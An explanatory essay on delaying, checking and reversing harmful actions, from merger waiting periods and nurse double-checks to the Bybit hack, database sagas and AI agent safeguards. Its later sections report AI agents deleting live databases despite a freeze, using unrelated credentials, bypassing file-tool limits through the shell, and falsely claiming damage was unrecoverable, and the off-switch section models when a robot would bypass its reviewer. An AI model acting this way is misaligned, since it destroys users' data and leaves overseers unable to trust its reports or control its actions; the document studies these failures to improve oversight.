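For decades, the US government could sue over a harmful merger but often could not stop it in time. The best-known case began when El Paso Natural Gas, the only company supplying gas to California customers from outside the state, bought Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which wanted to compete there. The Justice Department sued, and after seven years the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give the company up "without delay", but that took another ten years. Baer (1996), who then headed the competition bureau of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), cited an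 estimate that El Paso made $10 million each year it kept the company.

Suing to block a merger did not suspend it. For that, the government needed a preliminary injunction, a court order that would hold the deal until the court decided the case. It had to prepare its request before the companies merged, and it often learned of a deal too late. Between 1956 and 1971, it challenged 167 mergers but sought an injunction in only 50.

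The government eventually won about 90 percent of its merger cases in roughly that period, so persuading judges was not its main difficulty. Baer cites a study by Kenneth Elzinga in which 90 percent of cases ended with an unsuccessful or deficient remedy. Only four cases had an adequate remedy, and in three of those the government had stopped the merger before it closed. By the end of a long case, the buyer had usually combined the two companies' equipment, staff and trademarks, leaving no independent business to restore. The buyer also kept the profits while the case continued, so it had good reason to drag it out.

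Advance notice alone did not solve this. The FTC set up its own notification program in 1969 but had no power to make companies wait. They could close a deal while FTC staff were still collecting information, and they had little reason to supply it quickly.

### The Hart-Scott-Rodino waiting period

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report certain deals to the FTC and the Justice Department, and then to wait. If the agency investigating the deal needs more information, it issues a "Second Request", which extends the wait.

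| Stage | Most deals | Cash tender offers and bankruptcy sales |
|---|---|---|
| After the first filing | 30 days | 15 days |
| After a Second Request | 30 days from when both companies have substantially complied | 10 days from when the buyer has substantially complied |

(In a cash tender offer, the buyer offers cash directly to the target's shareholders.)

The last stage begins only once the companies have supplied the information, so slow answers, which used to help the companies, now delay their deal. Baer reported that the agencies got much better cooperation as a result.

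Once the time is up, the companies may close the deal if the agency has taken no action. To stop them, the agency normally has to get an injunction from a federal court. In August 2025 the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences' $945 million purchase of JenaValve, another developer of heart valves. The court issued an injunction, and the companies dropped the deal. In another case that year, the court ruled against the FTC.

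The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 2,006 reported deals in the year to September 2025. The agencies issued 41 Second Requests, about 2 percent of the deals in which they could have done so. They took 18 enforcement actions, two of them over deals that nobody had reported under the Act:

- Five led to contested lawsuits.
- Five led to settlements with conditions, such as selling part of a business.
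- In four, the companies restructured the deal after the Justice Department raised concerns.
- In four, the companies abandoned the deal before the agency sued.

These figures don't give the miss rate, because nobody knows how many harmful deals went ahead. They also leave out deals that companies never proposed because they expected a challenge. An abandoned deal doesn't prove that the agency was right, either. The FTC says it tries to count only deals dropped over competition concerns, but a company may give up a lawful deal if months of delay and litigation would cost more than the deal is worth. A power to delay can therefore stop an action that the final verdict would have allowed.

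Harmless deals have to wait too, although the agencies can end the first waiting period early. They granted 1,102 of 1,374 requests to do so in fiscal year 2016, only eight of 2,983 from 2022 to 2024, and 265 of 911 in 2025. How long ordinary companies wait therefore depends heavily on how the agencies run the procedure.

Nothing physically prevents companies from closing early. The law relies on a penalty of up to $53,088 a day, or about $1.6 million for 30 days, which is small next to a billion-dollar deal. Companies that close early also risk a lawsuit over the merger itself. *Gun jumping* means taking control before the wait is over. Three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, or 0.4 percent of the value of their $1.4 billion deal, because the target had let the buyers run important parts of its business too soon.

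Some deals close without a waiting period. Most acquisitions below a threshold, which rose to $126.4 million in February 2025, need no notice, although the agencies can still challenge them. In fiscal year 2025, the agencies received 31 late filings for deals that had already closed. They generally don't seek a penalty for a first, accidental failure to file if the company corrects it promptly and explains it.

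Baer contrasts El Paso with a 1995 case in which Questar, the only company carrying gas to Salt Lake City, tried to buy half of its one potential rival. The FTC investigated before the deal closed and prepared to seek an injunction, and the companies abandoned the deal within months. Baer was praising his own agency's program, and two cases prove little by themselves. But the earlier failures give him a strong argument, because the government won most of those cases and could still rarely restore the companies to what they had been.

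### Whether the second person really checks

Dual control can greatly reduce the miss rate if two people make independent mistakes. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the example of a person who detects 70 percent of faults. Two such people working independently would detect 91 percent, and three would detect 97.3 percent. More generally:

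P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed)

If two people check the same actions and each misses 30 percent of the problems, the share that gets past both depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If their mistakes are independent, 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, of the problems get past both. If the second person misses 80 percent of what the first one missed, 24 percent do. The second person's overall accuracy therefore matters less than how often they catch the first person's mistakes.

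Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses they watched. Only 36 of these doses received an independent double check. Another 3,296 received a *primed* check, in which the first nurse shared information that might influence the second. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

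Doses with a required double check did not have significantly fewer errors. The best estimate was 11 percent lower odds of an error, with a 95 percent interval from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. Each check averaged 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. This is evidence against spending so much time on primed checks, but 36 independent checks are too few to show whether independence helps.

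When double-checking was optional, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for doses that nurses double-checked. People may check more seriously when they see a reason to. The nurses who chose to check may also have been more careful anyway, since the study did not assign checks at random. An earlier review, Koyama and colleagues' *Effectiveness of double checking*, covered 13 studies and rated three as good quality. Only one of those three found a significant reduction in errors, and none of the 13 measured harm to patients.

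A rule that requires two signatures cannot ensure that both signers think about the dose. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes primed checks as "performative at best". One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague among the reasons that nurses skip or shorten checks. It also notes that each nurse may leave responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague.

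Cymek tested in a laboratory whether people make less effort when they know someone else is doing the same job. Participants searched 320 images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E. Pairs whose members could not see each other's answers found 71 percent of the letters, compared with 40 percent for people working alone. Combining the answers of two people who worked alone would have given about 64 percent, so there was no sign that people in pairs made less effort. The pairs raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 over the whole task compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

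In a second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first inspector. The marks were correct for three quarters of the task and then stopped, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. The difference between second inspectors and people working alone was not significant. After the marks stopped, the pairs still found 67 percent of the letters, compared with 36 percent for people working alone.

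These participants had nothing else to do. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, people had three tasks at once, and second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results checked substantially less. That workload is probably closer to conditions on a busy ward. A second check seems worthwhile when the second person has time to repeat the work and doesn't start from the first person's answer.

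### Three signatures at Bybit

In February 2025 thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, even though the transaction that gave them control had all the required signatures. Bybit kept the money in a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain. The contract released the money only if at least three authorised people signed. They viewed each transaction on a website run by Safe, which supplied the contract, and then signed it on *hardware wallets*, small devices that hold the signing keys.

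Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the theft:

1. The attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and changed the website's code. The new code behaved normally except when Bybit used this particular wallet.
2. A signer opened what appeared to be a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets.
3. The code replaced the transaction just before the website sent it to the signer's device.
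4. After the signer approved it, the code put the original details back beside the new signature, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.
5. Once they had enough signatures, the attackers submitted the replacement transaction themselves.
6. That transaction moved no money. It made the wallet run the attackers' program instead of Safe's, and they then used this program to empty it.

The hardware wallets received the real transaction, but much of it was a long string of letters and digits that few people could interpret. One field had changed from 0 to 1, which allowed outside code to alter the wallet itself. Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with the same setting in January, so the change was not a clear warning. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said he had not verified the data on his device before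 signing.

Requiring three signatures protects against one dishonest signer or one stolen key. It gave little protection here because, as Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out, all the signers relied on the same compromised website. A simple model shows the effect. Let c be the chance that an attack on a shared display deceives everyone, and m the chance that each signer independently misses a bad transaction when the display is honest. With n signers:

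P(all miss) = c + (1 − c) × mⁿ

If c is 1 percent and m is 10 percent, one signer misses 10.9 percent of bad transactions, three miss 1.1 percent, and ten still miss 1.0 percent. Adding signers cannot bring the total below c, but giving them separate ways to read the transaction can.

Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler contract that allows only the transfers Bybit needs, so that a hardware wallet can show them in readable form. They also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules. Separating the duties of approving and submitting transactions would also help. Bybit's contract accepted a correctly signed transaction from anyone, so the attackers did not need a Bybit employee to submit it.

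### Delaying a blockchain transaction

Another remedy is a *timelock*, a contract that holds an approved transaction for a fixed time before it can run. During that time, authorised people can cancel it. With a 24-hour timelock, the change to Bybit's wallet would have been visible for a day before it took effect, and an authorised person who read it with software other than Safe's website could have cancelled it. But the delay helps only if someone makes that check, and if everyone had still trusted the website, the theft would have succeeded a day later.

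The delay also has to cover changes to the wallet's program and to the timelock itself, since an attacker could otherwise remove the delay before making a transfer. A timelock that applied only to large transfers would have let the Bybit transaction through, because that transaction moved no money.

Suppose a reviewer of held transactions takes six hours on average to find a bad one, with the same random variation as in the earlier queue model. The chance of finding it within a delay of D hours is 1 − e^(−D/6), which is 15 percent for a one-hour delay and 98 percent for a 24-hour delay.

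The same delay also holds up repairs in an emergency. A bug that loses $1 million an hour will lose $24 million if the fix has to wait 24 hours. If a thief has copied some of the signing keys, the owner will want to move the money to a new wallet immediately, but that transfer has to wait too. An exchange also has to pay customers while transfers from its main wallet are on hold, so it needs to keep more money in wallets connected to the internet, which are easier to rob.

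Designers can reduce this drawback by letting a pause take effect at once while transfers and program changes wait. A mistaken pause is usually easier to fix than a theft. However, whoever controls the pause can also lock customers out of their money, and a pause is not enough in some emergencies because they require a transfer or a repair.

### Two people to confirm a biometric match

The EU's AI Act will require at least two people to separately verify and confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before the organisation using the system takes any action or decision based on it. The requirement, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers remote systems, which can, for instance, match a face on camera to a database without the person's active involvement. On paper, this is a binding, fail-closed check that must be carried out by people with the necessary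 competence, training and authority.

Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption could remove the second check in some of the cases where a false match does the most harm, such as arrests.

As of December 2026 the rule does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market or in use before the new date fall under the Act's high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

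The requirement for separate verification suggests that both people must examine the match themselves. But the article does not say that the second person must decide before learning the first one's answer, so that answer could influence the second check, as it does in hospitals. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Even two people who decide independently may make the same mistake if they compare the same blurred image with the same photograph of a lookalike.

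## Cancelling, rolling back and compensating

When a check misses a bad action or finishes too late, someone may still be able to reverse it. "Reversing" can mean three different things, which an online shop's mistakes illustrate:

- *Cancelling* stops an action that is still pending. A customer who ordered the wrong laptop can cancel before the warehouse ships it.
- *Restoring*, or rolling back, returns a system to an earlier state. If a faulty program overwrites the shop's stock list, staff can load last night's copy.
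- *Compensating* makes up for an effect that stands. If the shop delivers the wrong laptop, it can collect it and refund the price, but the customer has still gone a week without a computer.

It matters whether an action can be cancelled, rolled back or compensated for. For example, restoring a bank's database to yesterday's state erases the record of today's cash withdrawals but doesn't bring back the cash.

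### The commit point in a database

Database engineers worked out much of the theory. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, describes how a database can use a log of every change to make a transaction take effect completely or not at all. Suppose a customer moves $100 from savings to a current account:

1. The database lowers the savings balance from $500 to $400 and logs both numbers.
2. It raises the current account from $200 to $300 and logs both numbers.
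3. It writes a *commit record* to the log. This is the transaction's commit point.

If the computer crashes before step 3, the database uses the old values in the log to undo its changes. If the crash comes after step 3, it uses the new values to redo any change that the crash wiped out. A second crash may interrupt this repair, so the database must be able to repeat it safely, for example by setting a balance to $500 instead of adding $100, which would give the wrong balance if done twice.

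The database hides a transaction's changes from other transactions until it commits. Otherwise, a second transaction could pay out some of the $300 and commit, and the database could no longer undo the first one cleanly. Once a transaction has committed, only another transaction can correct it. In Gray's example, an employer who has paid someone too little makes another payment.

Gray calls an action *real* if nobody can undo it, such as dispensing cash or moving part of an airplane's wing. The database should log such an action and carry it out only after the commit. A cash machine then pays out only once the debit is certain, and a number on each payout prevents a second payout after a restart. This protects against crashes and abandoned transactions, but not against a thief with a stolen card, whose withdrawal commits like any other.

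### A trip whose third booking fails

Booking a trip can take days. If a database hid every change until the end, other customers could not book the same flights in the meantime. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, split such a long transaction into steps that each commit separately. Each step T has a compensating step C. For a *saga* of n steps, the system guarantees one of two sequences:

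T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

Either every step of a saga succeeds, or the saga stops after completing only some steps and the system compensates for those steps in reverse order.

Suppose a traveller needs a flight, a hotel room and a rental car. The flight has two seats left and the hotel has one room.

| Event | Seats left | Rooms left | What other customers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saga books a seat (T₁) | 1 | 1 | One seat left |
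| Ana books a seat for herself | 0 | 1 | A full flight |
| The saga books the room (T₂) | 0 | 0 | A full hotel, so Ben books elsewhere |
| The car company has no cars, so T₃ fails | 0 | 0 | No change |
| The saga cancels the room (C₂) | 0 | 1 | One room left |
| The saga cancels the seat (C₁) | 1 | 1 | One seat left |

The flight started with two seats and ends with one, because Ana has the other. If the saga had restored the original number, the airline would have sold Ana's seat twice. A compensating step therefore has to add one seat to the current total instead of writing back the old total.

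The saga has reversed its own steps, but Ben has gone to another hotel because of a booking that was later cancelled. The hotel may have lost the money he would have paid, and no step in the saga compensates it. If the hotel charges a cancellation fee, the traveller is also worse off than before.

A compensating step can fail too, for instance if the hotel's website is down. If each one works 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, a saga that has to compensate for ten steps will succeed at all ten only about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰). Gray's last resort is to send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". He thought this was still better than the manual methods of 1981, because the system keeps a list of what someone has to undo.

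### Actions that stand unless someone objects

Some systems let an action go ahead provisionally, so that people have time to stop or reverse it. This works only if someone notices the problem before a deadline and the message, money or data can still be retrieved.

| Arrangement | Deadline | Who has to notice | What must still be within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed email | Seconds | The sender | The unsent message |
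| Card dispute | Weeks or months | The cardholder | Money from the merchant or its bank |
| Final settlement between banks | None after finality | The payer, who then needs the recipient or a court | Money the recipient still has |
| Optimistic rollup | Typically about a week | Anyone who recomputes the result | Assets locked on the main blockchain |

Gmail can hold a message for up to 30 seconds after the user presses "send". Pressing "undo" during that time cancels the send rather than reversing it, because the message has not left yet. The delay helps a person who spots a wrong address right away, but not someone whose AI agent sends email overnight.

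A card payment can be reversed after it has gone through. A cardholder who never received the goods can dispute the charge, and the cardholder's bank can take the money back from the merchant's bank, which recovers it from the merchant. The merchant's bank can usually do this because the merchant has a continuing account with it. If the merchant has disappeared, its bank normally bears the loss. The procedure can also reverse a valid payment, since a dishonest customer can keep the goods and get the money back.

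*Settlement finality* is a rule that nobody can unwind a payment between banks after a certain moment. Without it, a court dealing with a failed bank could cancel payments that other banks had already passed on, and those banks might then fail as well. The EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 protects transfer orders that entered a designated payment system before a participant became insolvent. Each system's rules set the moment after which participants cannot revoke an order. A payer who makes a mistake can still ask for the money back or sue, but any money returned would be a new payment. Finality therefore protects recipients but makes it harder for senders to recover a bad payment, so checks before the commit point become more important.

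An *optimistic rollup* processes transactions away from a main blockchain, such as Ethereum, and posts the results there. To save work, the main blockchain doesn't recompute them. A result becomes final after a challenge period unless someone proves it wrong during that time. In a common design, the challenger and the party defending the result repeatedly halve the disputed computation until they disagree about a single step, and the main blockchain runs only that step. Forty halvings are enough for a computation of a trillion steps, since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion.

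Users who move assets back to the main blockchain must wait until the challenge period is over, so a thief who posts a false result cannot withdraw the money before others have had time to challenge it. One honest challenger can stop a false result, but needs the transaction data, working software and a way to get the challenge onto the main blockchain in time. If nobody checks, a false result becomes final, so the arrangement fails open.

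### What happens when agents damage files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without approval prompts.)

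Most reports had more than one cause. The harness around the model contributed to 218, the model to 168 and the user's review to 105. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools but the agent could get the same result through a shell command. In 130, the model did something the user hadn't wanted. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because an unquoted tilde stands for that directory. In 28, the user's instruction had dropped out of the agent's context, as Yue's did. In 80, users had approved everything automatically.

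Where the reports made clear what users could recover, the outcomes were:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Easy recovery, for example from version control | 31% |
| Recovery with substantial effort, for example from backups | 29% |
| Permanent loss of some data | 17% |
| Permanent loss of all the affected data | 23% |

The 40 percent with permanent losses probably overstates the danger of a typical accident, since people rarely write public reports about a file they restored in a minute. Still, serious losses happen even though version control and backups are widely available. Version control tracks only the files someone has added to it, and an agent can delete the folder that holds the history.

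Agents are also poor at noticing damage. In cases where the agent's reaction was known, 68 percent of the time it carried on as if nothing had happened, and another 11 percent of the time it made false statements about the damage. Most users noticed immediately, but 10 percent found out later and 8 percent remained unaware.

### Holding an agent's changes until review

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that moves the commit point from each command to the end of the agent's session. It has three parts:

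- Every change goes to a staging area. The agent sees the changed files and can work with them, but the real files stay as they were until the user reviews the changes and commits them. The agent cannot commit them itself.
- After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can go back to any earlier snapshot.
- YoloFS controls access to sensitive files in advance, because nobody can make an agent unread a password. If no rule covers a file, it can hold the request and ask the user.

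The YoloFS test used 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code asked the user before proceeding in one task and let the damage happen in the other ten. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in eight tasks. In the remaining three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. For example, one deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour.

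The real files were still intact in all three cases, but they would stay intact only if the user spotted the problem in the final review. The user might miss it because of approval fatigue, although they have only one list of changes to review per session.

On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99 percent of the time with YoloFS and 98 percent without it, and the average number of interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4 with YoloFS. In a single-threaded test, reading and writing files was at most 2 percent slower than on an ordinary filesystem. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the agent may find unexpected changes harder to spot in a large project. Staging also covers only files, so YoloFS can't undo a command that sends an email or deletes a database on another company's server.

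### Undo for effects on other systems

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Rollback for outside effects, such as payments, was even rarer.

Most designs that attempt compensation adapt the saga. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs each completed action. When a step fails, the program first retries it if the error looks temporary, then prompts the model for an alternative. If that fails too, it compensates for the logged actions, starting with those that depend on others, and sends the result to the model so it can make a new plan. *SagaLLM* (2025) also saves each action's inputs and outputs, so the system can compensate for an action long afterward, even if the agent that took it is no longer available.

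Retrying an action can do damage. If an agent sends a payment and gets no reply, the payment may have gone through, and a retry could pay twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) considers a retry safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not happen, or if repeating it would have no further effect. Otherwise, the agent should check with the payment service before retrying.

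After a rollback, an agent may also remember changes that have been undone, such as a fix to a settings file. To prevent this, *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context together with its environment, while keeping a memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) separates reusable lessons from facts that held only in the abandoned attempt. The agent would keep "the installer needs a newer version" and drop "the settings file is fixed".

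*GATE-DT* (Rajankar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests a system for online shops that combines checks before an action with compensation afterward. If a multi-step order fails partway, the system suspends the agent, compensates for the reversible steps and has the rest reconciled before the agent can resume. In an emulated shop under simultaneous failures, attacks and heavy demand, the share of executed actions that broke the rules fell from 8.8 to 1.9 percent. The slowest 5 percent of authorisations took at least 19 milliseconds longer than before, and the share of legitimate actions put on hold rose from 0.9 to 4.1 percent. These results are for the whole system, so the improvement may come mainly from the checks rather than the compensation.

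### The Replit and PocketOS deletions

AI agents deleted two companies' live databases in seconds. Both companies recovered their data after first being told that recovery was impossible or uncertain.

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to delete | "Seconds", according to the agent | 9 seconds, according to the founder |
| First information about recovery | The agent claimed that rollback was impossible | The hosting company had no answer after more than 30 hours |
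| What came back | The database, through the ordinary rollback function | The database, apparently in full, from the hosting company |
| Time to recovery | The user reported the loss and the recovery on the same day | About three days |

Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Despite his freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent told him that rollback would not work and, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY (2025), that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's documentation already stated that rollback included database changes, as The Stack (2025) pointed out. A user who trusted the agent's claims would have lost recoverable data.

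PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its database with the hosting company Railway. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry), a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had a problem with login credentials in a test environment. PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided to delete a storage volume, found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single command. The volume held the live database and its backups.

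Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything, so he restored a backup that was three months old. That Saturday, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same kind of command on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway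 employee answered that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The PocketOS recovery suggests that the employee was describing what Railway promised its customers, and that Railway could sometimes do more.

Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, but its API, the interface that programs use, carried them out at once. Since the incident, Railway (2026) has applied the same delay to API deletions, so the owner can cancel a mistaken one without anyone having to search for backups. Crane noticed within minutes, so the delay would have saved his data. Railway also emails the owner a link for restoring the volume, which helps an owner who hasn't noticed the deletion.

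The delay can cause confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a user, meirelon, saw a volume still listed after deleting it, assumed the command had failed and kept repeating it. The repetition did no harm, but a system with delayed effects has to show clearly which actions are pending.

Two recoveries are too few to show that deleted data can usually be restored. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly erased months of work on a finished season.

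### Disclosure, trust and physical harm

Classical AI planning calls an action reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the starting state. By that definition, showing someone a secret is irreversible, because no command removes it from the reader's memory or from copies the reader has made. The owner of a leaked password can compensate by changing it, since the old password is useful only while a system accepts it, but a patient whose medical records leak has no equivalent remedy. Deleting the original file doesn't help, because the harm comes from the copies.

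Trust can also stay damaged after a complete recovery. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had said that the Replit agent also invented reports and user data. Rolling back the database could restore his records, but it gave him no reason to believe what the agent told him. He wrote that he would "never trust" Replit again, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. He later told Fortune, more mildly, that he would challenge an agent's claim that it had deleted a database. Checking such claims takes time, so the incident has a lasting effect even though the data was recovered.

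Physical actions are hard to reverse because nobody has stored the earlier state, as a database does when it keeps the old value. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave the examples of drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile. Compensation sometimes helps if it comes soon enough. A nurse who notices an insulin overdose can give the patient glucose, but if the response comes too late, the patient may suffer permanent brain damage. Delay also matters in less dangerous cases, such as that of PocketOS, which got its data back on Monday, two days after customers had been at the rental counters.

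Some effects cannot be adequately repaired, so engineers have to identify them before an agent acts. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in advance into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. *POLAR* (2026) goes further by working out concrete recovery steps for a proposed action and showing them to reviewers before they decide whether to approve it. The plan is only useful if its assumptions hold, though. For example, it should not rely on a backup that the same command would delete.

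## Who has the authority to stop an action

If nobody can adequately repair an action's effects, someone has to stop it beforehand. That takes the authority to stop it, the ability to judge whether it is bad, and *control of the mechanism* (the means to make it stop, such as withholding a signature or cutting the power). Different people or machines may hold each of these.

The signers at Bybit had the authority to refuse the harmful transaction and controlled the keys needed to approve it, but they could not judge it because their display was false. Summer Yue could see that her agent was deleting email and had the authority to stop it, but her messages did not trigger its stop command.

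### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that with AI agents, the person who has authority over an action can lack the ability to judge it, even when everyone follows the rules. They consider a common arrangement in software companies, where agents write code, automated tests check it, and a person approves each change before it goes live.

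Let G be the number of decisions per day that need approval, and H the number that the reviewer can properly understand. While G is no greater than H, the person who approves a change can also explain it. The trouble starts when

G > τ × H

where τ is a threshold that depends on the reviewers, their tools and how complicated the decisions are. Beyond it, the reviewer still has the authority to approve but no longer has what Romanchuk and Bondar call capacity, the ability to work out in the time available what a decision does and how it might fail. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority over it and capacity for it.

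Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to understand a change and can therefore review 24 in an eight-hour day. If agents produce 240 changes a day, the reviewer has two minutes for each. The company's records look the same in both cases because they show who approved a change, not whether that person understood it.

After an accident, the reviewer can point to the passing tests, and whoever runs the tests may point to the agent's own report. Romanchuk and Bondar sketch a program that treats a task as complete once the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks remain open and the agent has confirmed this twice. Another accepts the text "tests: pass" as evidence that tests ran, and neither program checks whether the code works.

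Romanchuk and Bondar think that adding more automated tests, the usual remedy, can widen the gap. Passing test results are quicker to read than code, so a busy reviewer who has more of them reads less code. Over time the reviewer also loses the habit of reading code, which lowers H.

Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is conceptual, and their examples are schematic. They did not measure the threshold τ, and they say that their conclusion requires only that some threshold exists. They offer no data for their claim that review breaks down abruptly at the threshold instead of getting gradually worse. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but that result tracks how many prompts they had seen, not how fast the prompts arrived.

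Protection can also improve while the responsibility vacuum widens. Suppose a reviewer working without tests catches 50 of 100 bad changes. The company adds tests that block 80 of them, and the reviewer, now less attentive, catches only a fifth of the other 20. Together they stop 84 instead of 50, although the reviewer understands less than before. Protection gets worse, however, for faults that no test covers, such as code that works but does something nobody asked for. The tests catch none of these, and the reviewer now catches a fifth of them instead of half.

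The tests in this example help because a failed test blocks the change whether or not the reviewer understands it. Someone still has to decide what the tests should block, but that person can study the rule once, without a queue of changes waiting. Romanchuk and Bondar mention a precedent from stock trading, where regulators introduced automatic trading halts after machines began trading too fast for people to supervise.

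They see three ways out of the vacuum:

- A company can slow its agents down to the speed of its reviewers, and lose much of the benefit of using them.
- It can make someone responsible for a whole batch of changes or a whole system.
- It can let the system approve its own changes and accept liability for the results, which leaves no individual responsible for any single decision.

Batch ownership seems the most practical for routine changes. The argument depends on each decision needing its own approval and on nobody owning the batch, so appointing an owner removes one of its premises. The owner can use acceptance sampling and answer for the overall error rate without understanding every change, provided they have the power to delay the batch. For rare actions with severe and irreversible effects, slowing down is probably justified.

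### The off-switch game

So far the machine has waited for the person's answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that can disable its own off switch would have a reason to wait. In the paper's model, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the person, where U may be positive or negative, and it has three choices.

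| The robot's choice | If the person says stop | If the person says go |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 0 | U |
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its expected results are:

- Acting without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Asking a person who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

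Asking is best because the person allows the action only when it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always judges correctly, asking is never worse than the other choices, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by asking. Neither does a robot that treats the off switch as a random event, because the person's decision then gives it no information about whether the action is good.

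The result changes when the person judges badly. In the example:

value of asking = 6 × (1 − false block rate) − 8 × miss rate

If a person catches only 13.6 percent of the bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and allows all the good ones, asking is worth 6 − 8 × 0.864, or about −0.9. That is better than acting without asking, but worse than doing nothing. The person would have to catch at least 25 percent of the bad actions for asking to be worthwhile.

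A poor reviewer makes the robot more cautious in this case, but can make it less cautious in others. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting without asking is worth 9 − 2 = 7. Asking the same reviewer is worth about 7.3 if they never refuse a good action, but less than 7 if they refuse more than about 3 percent of the good ones. The robot would then do better, by its own estimate, to bypass the reviewer, and sometimes it would be right to. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a machine would reach the same conclusion if it wrongly believed its user had a toddler's judgment.

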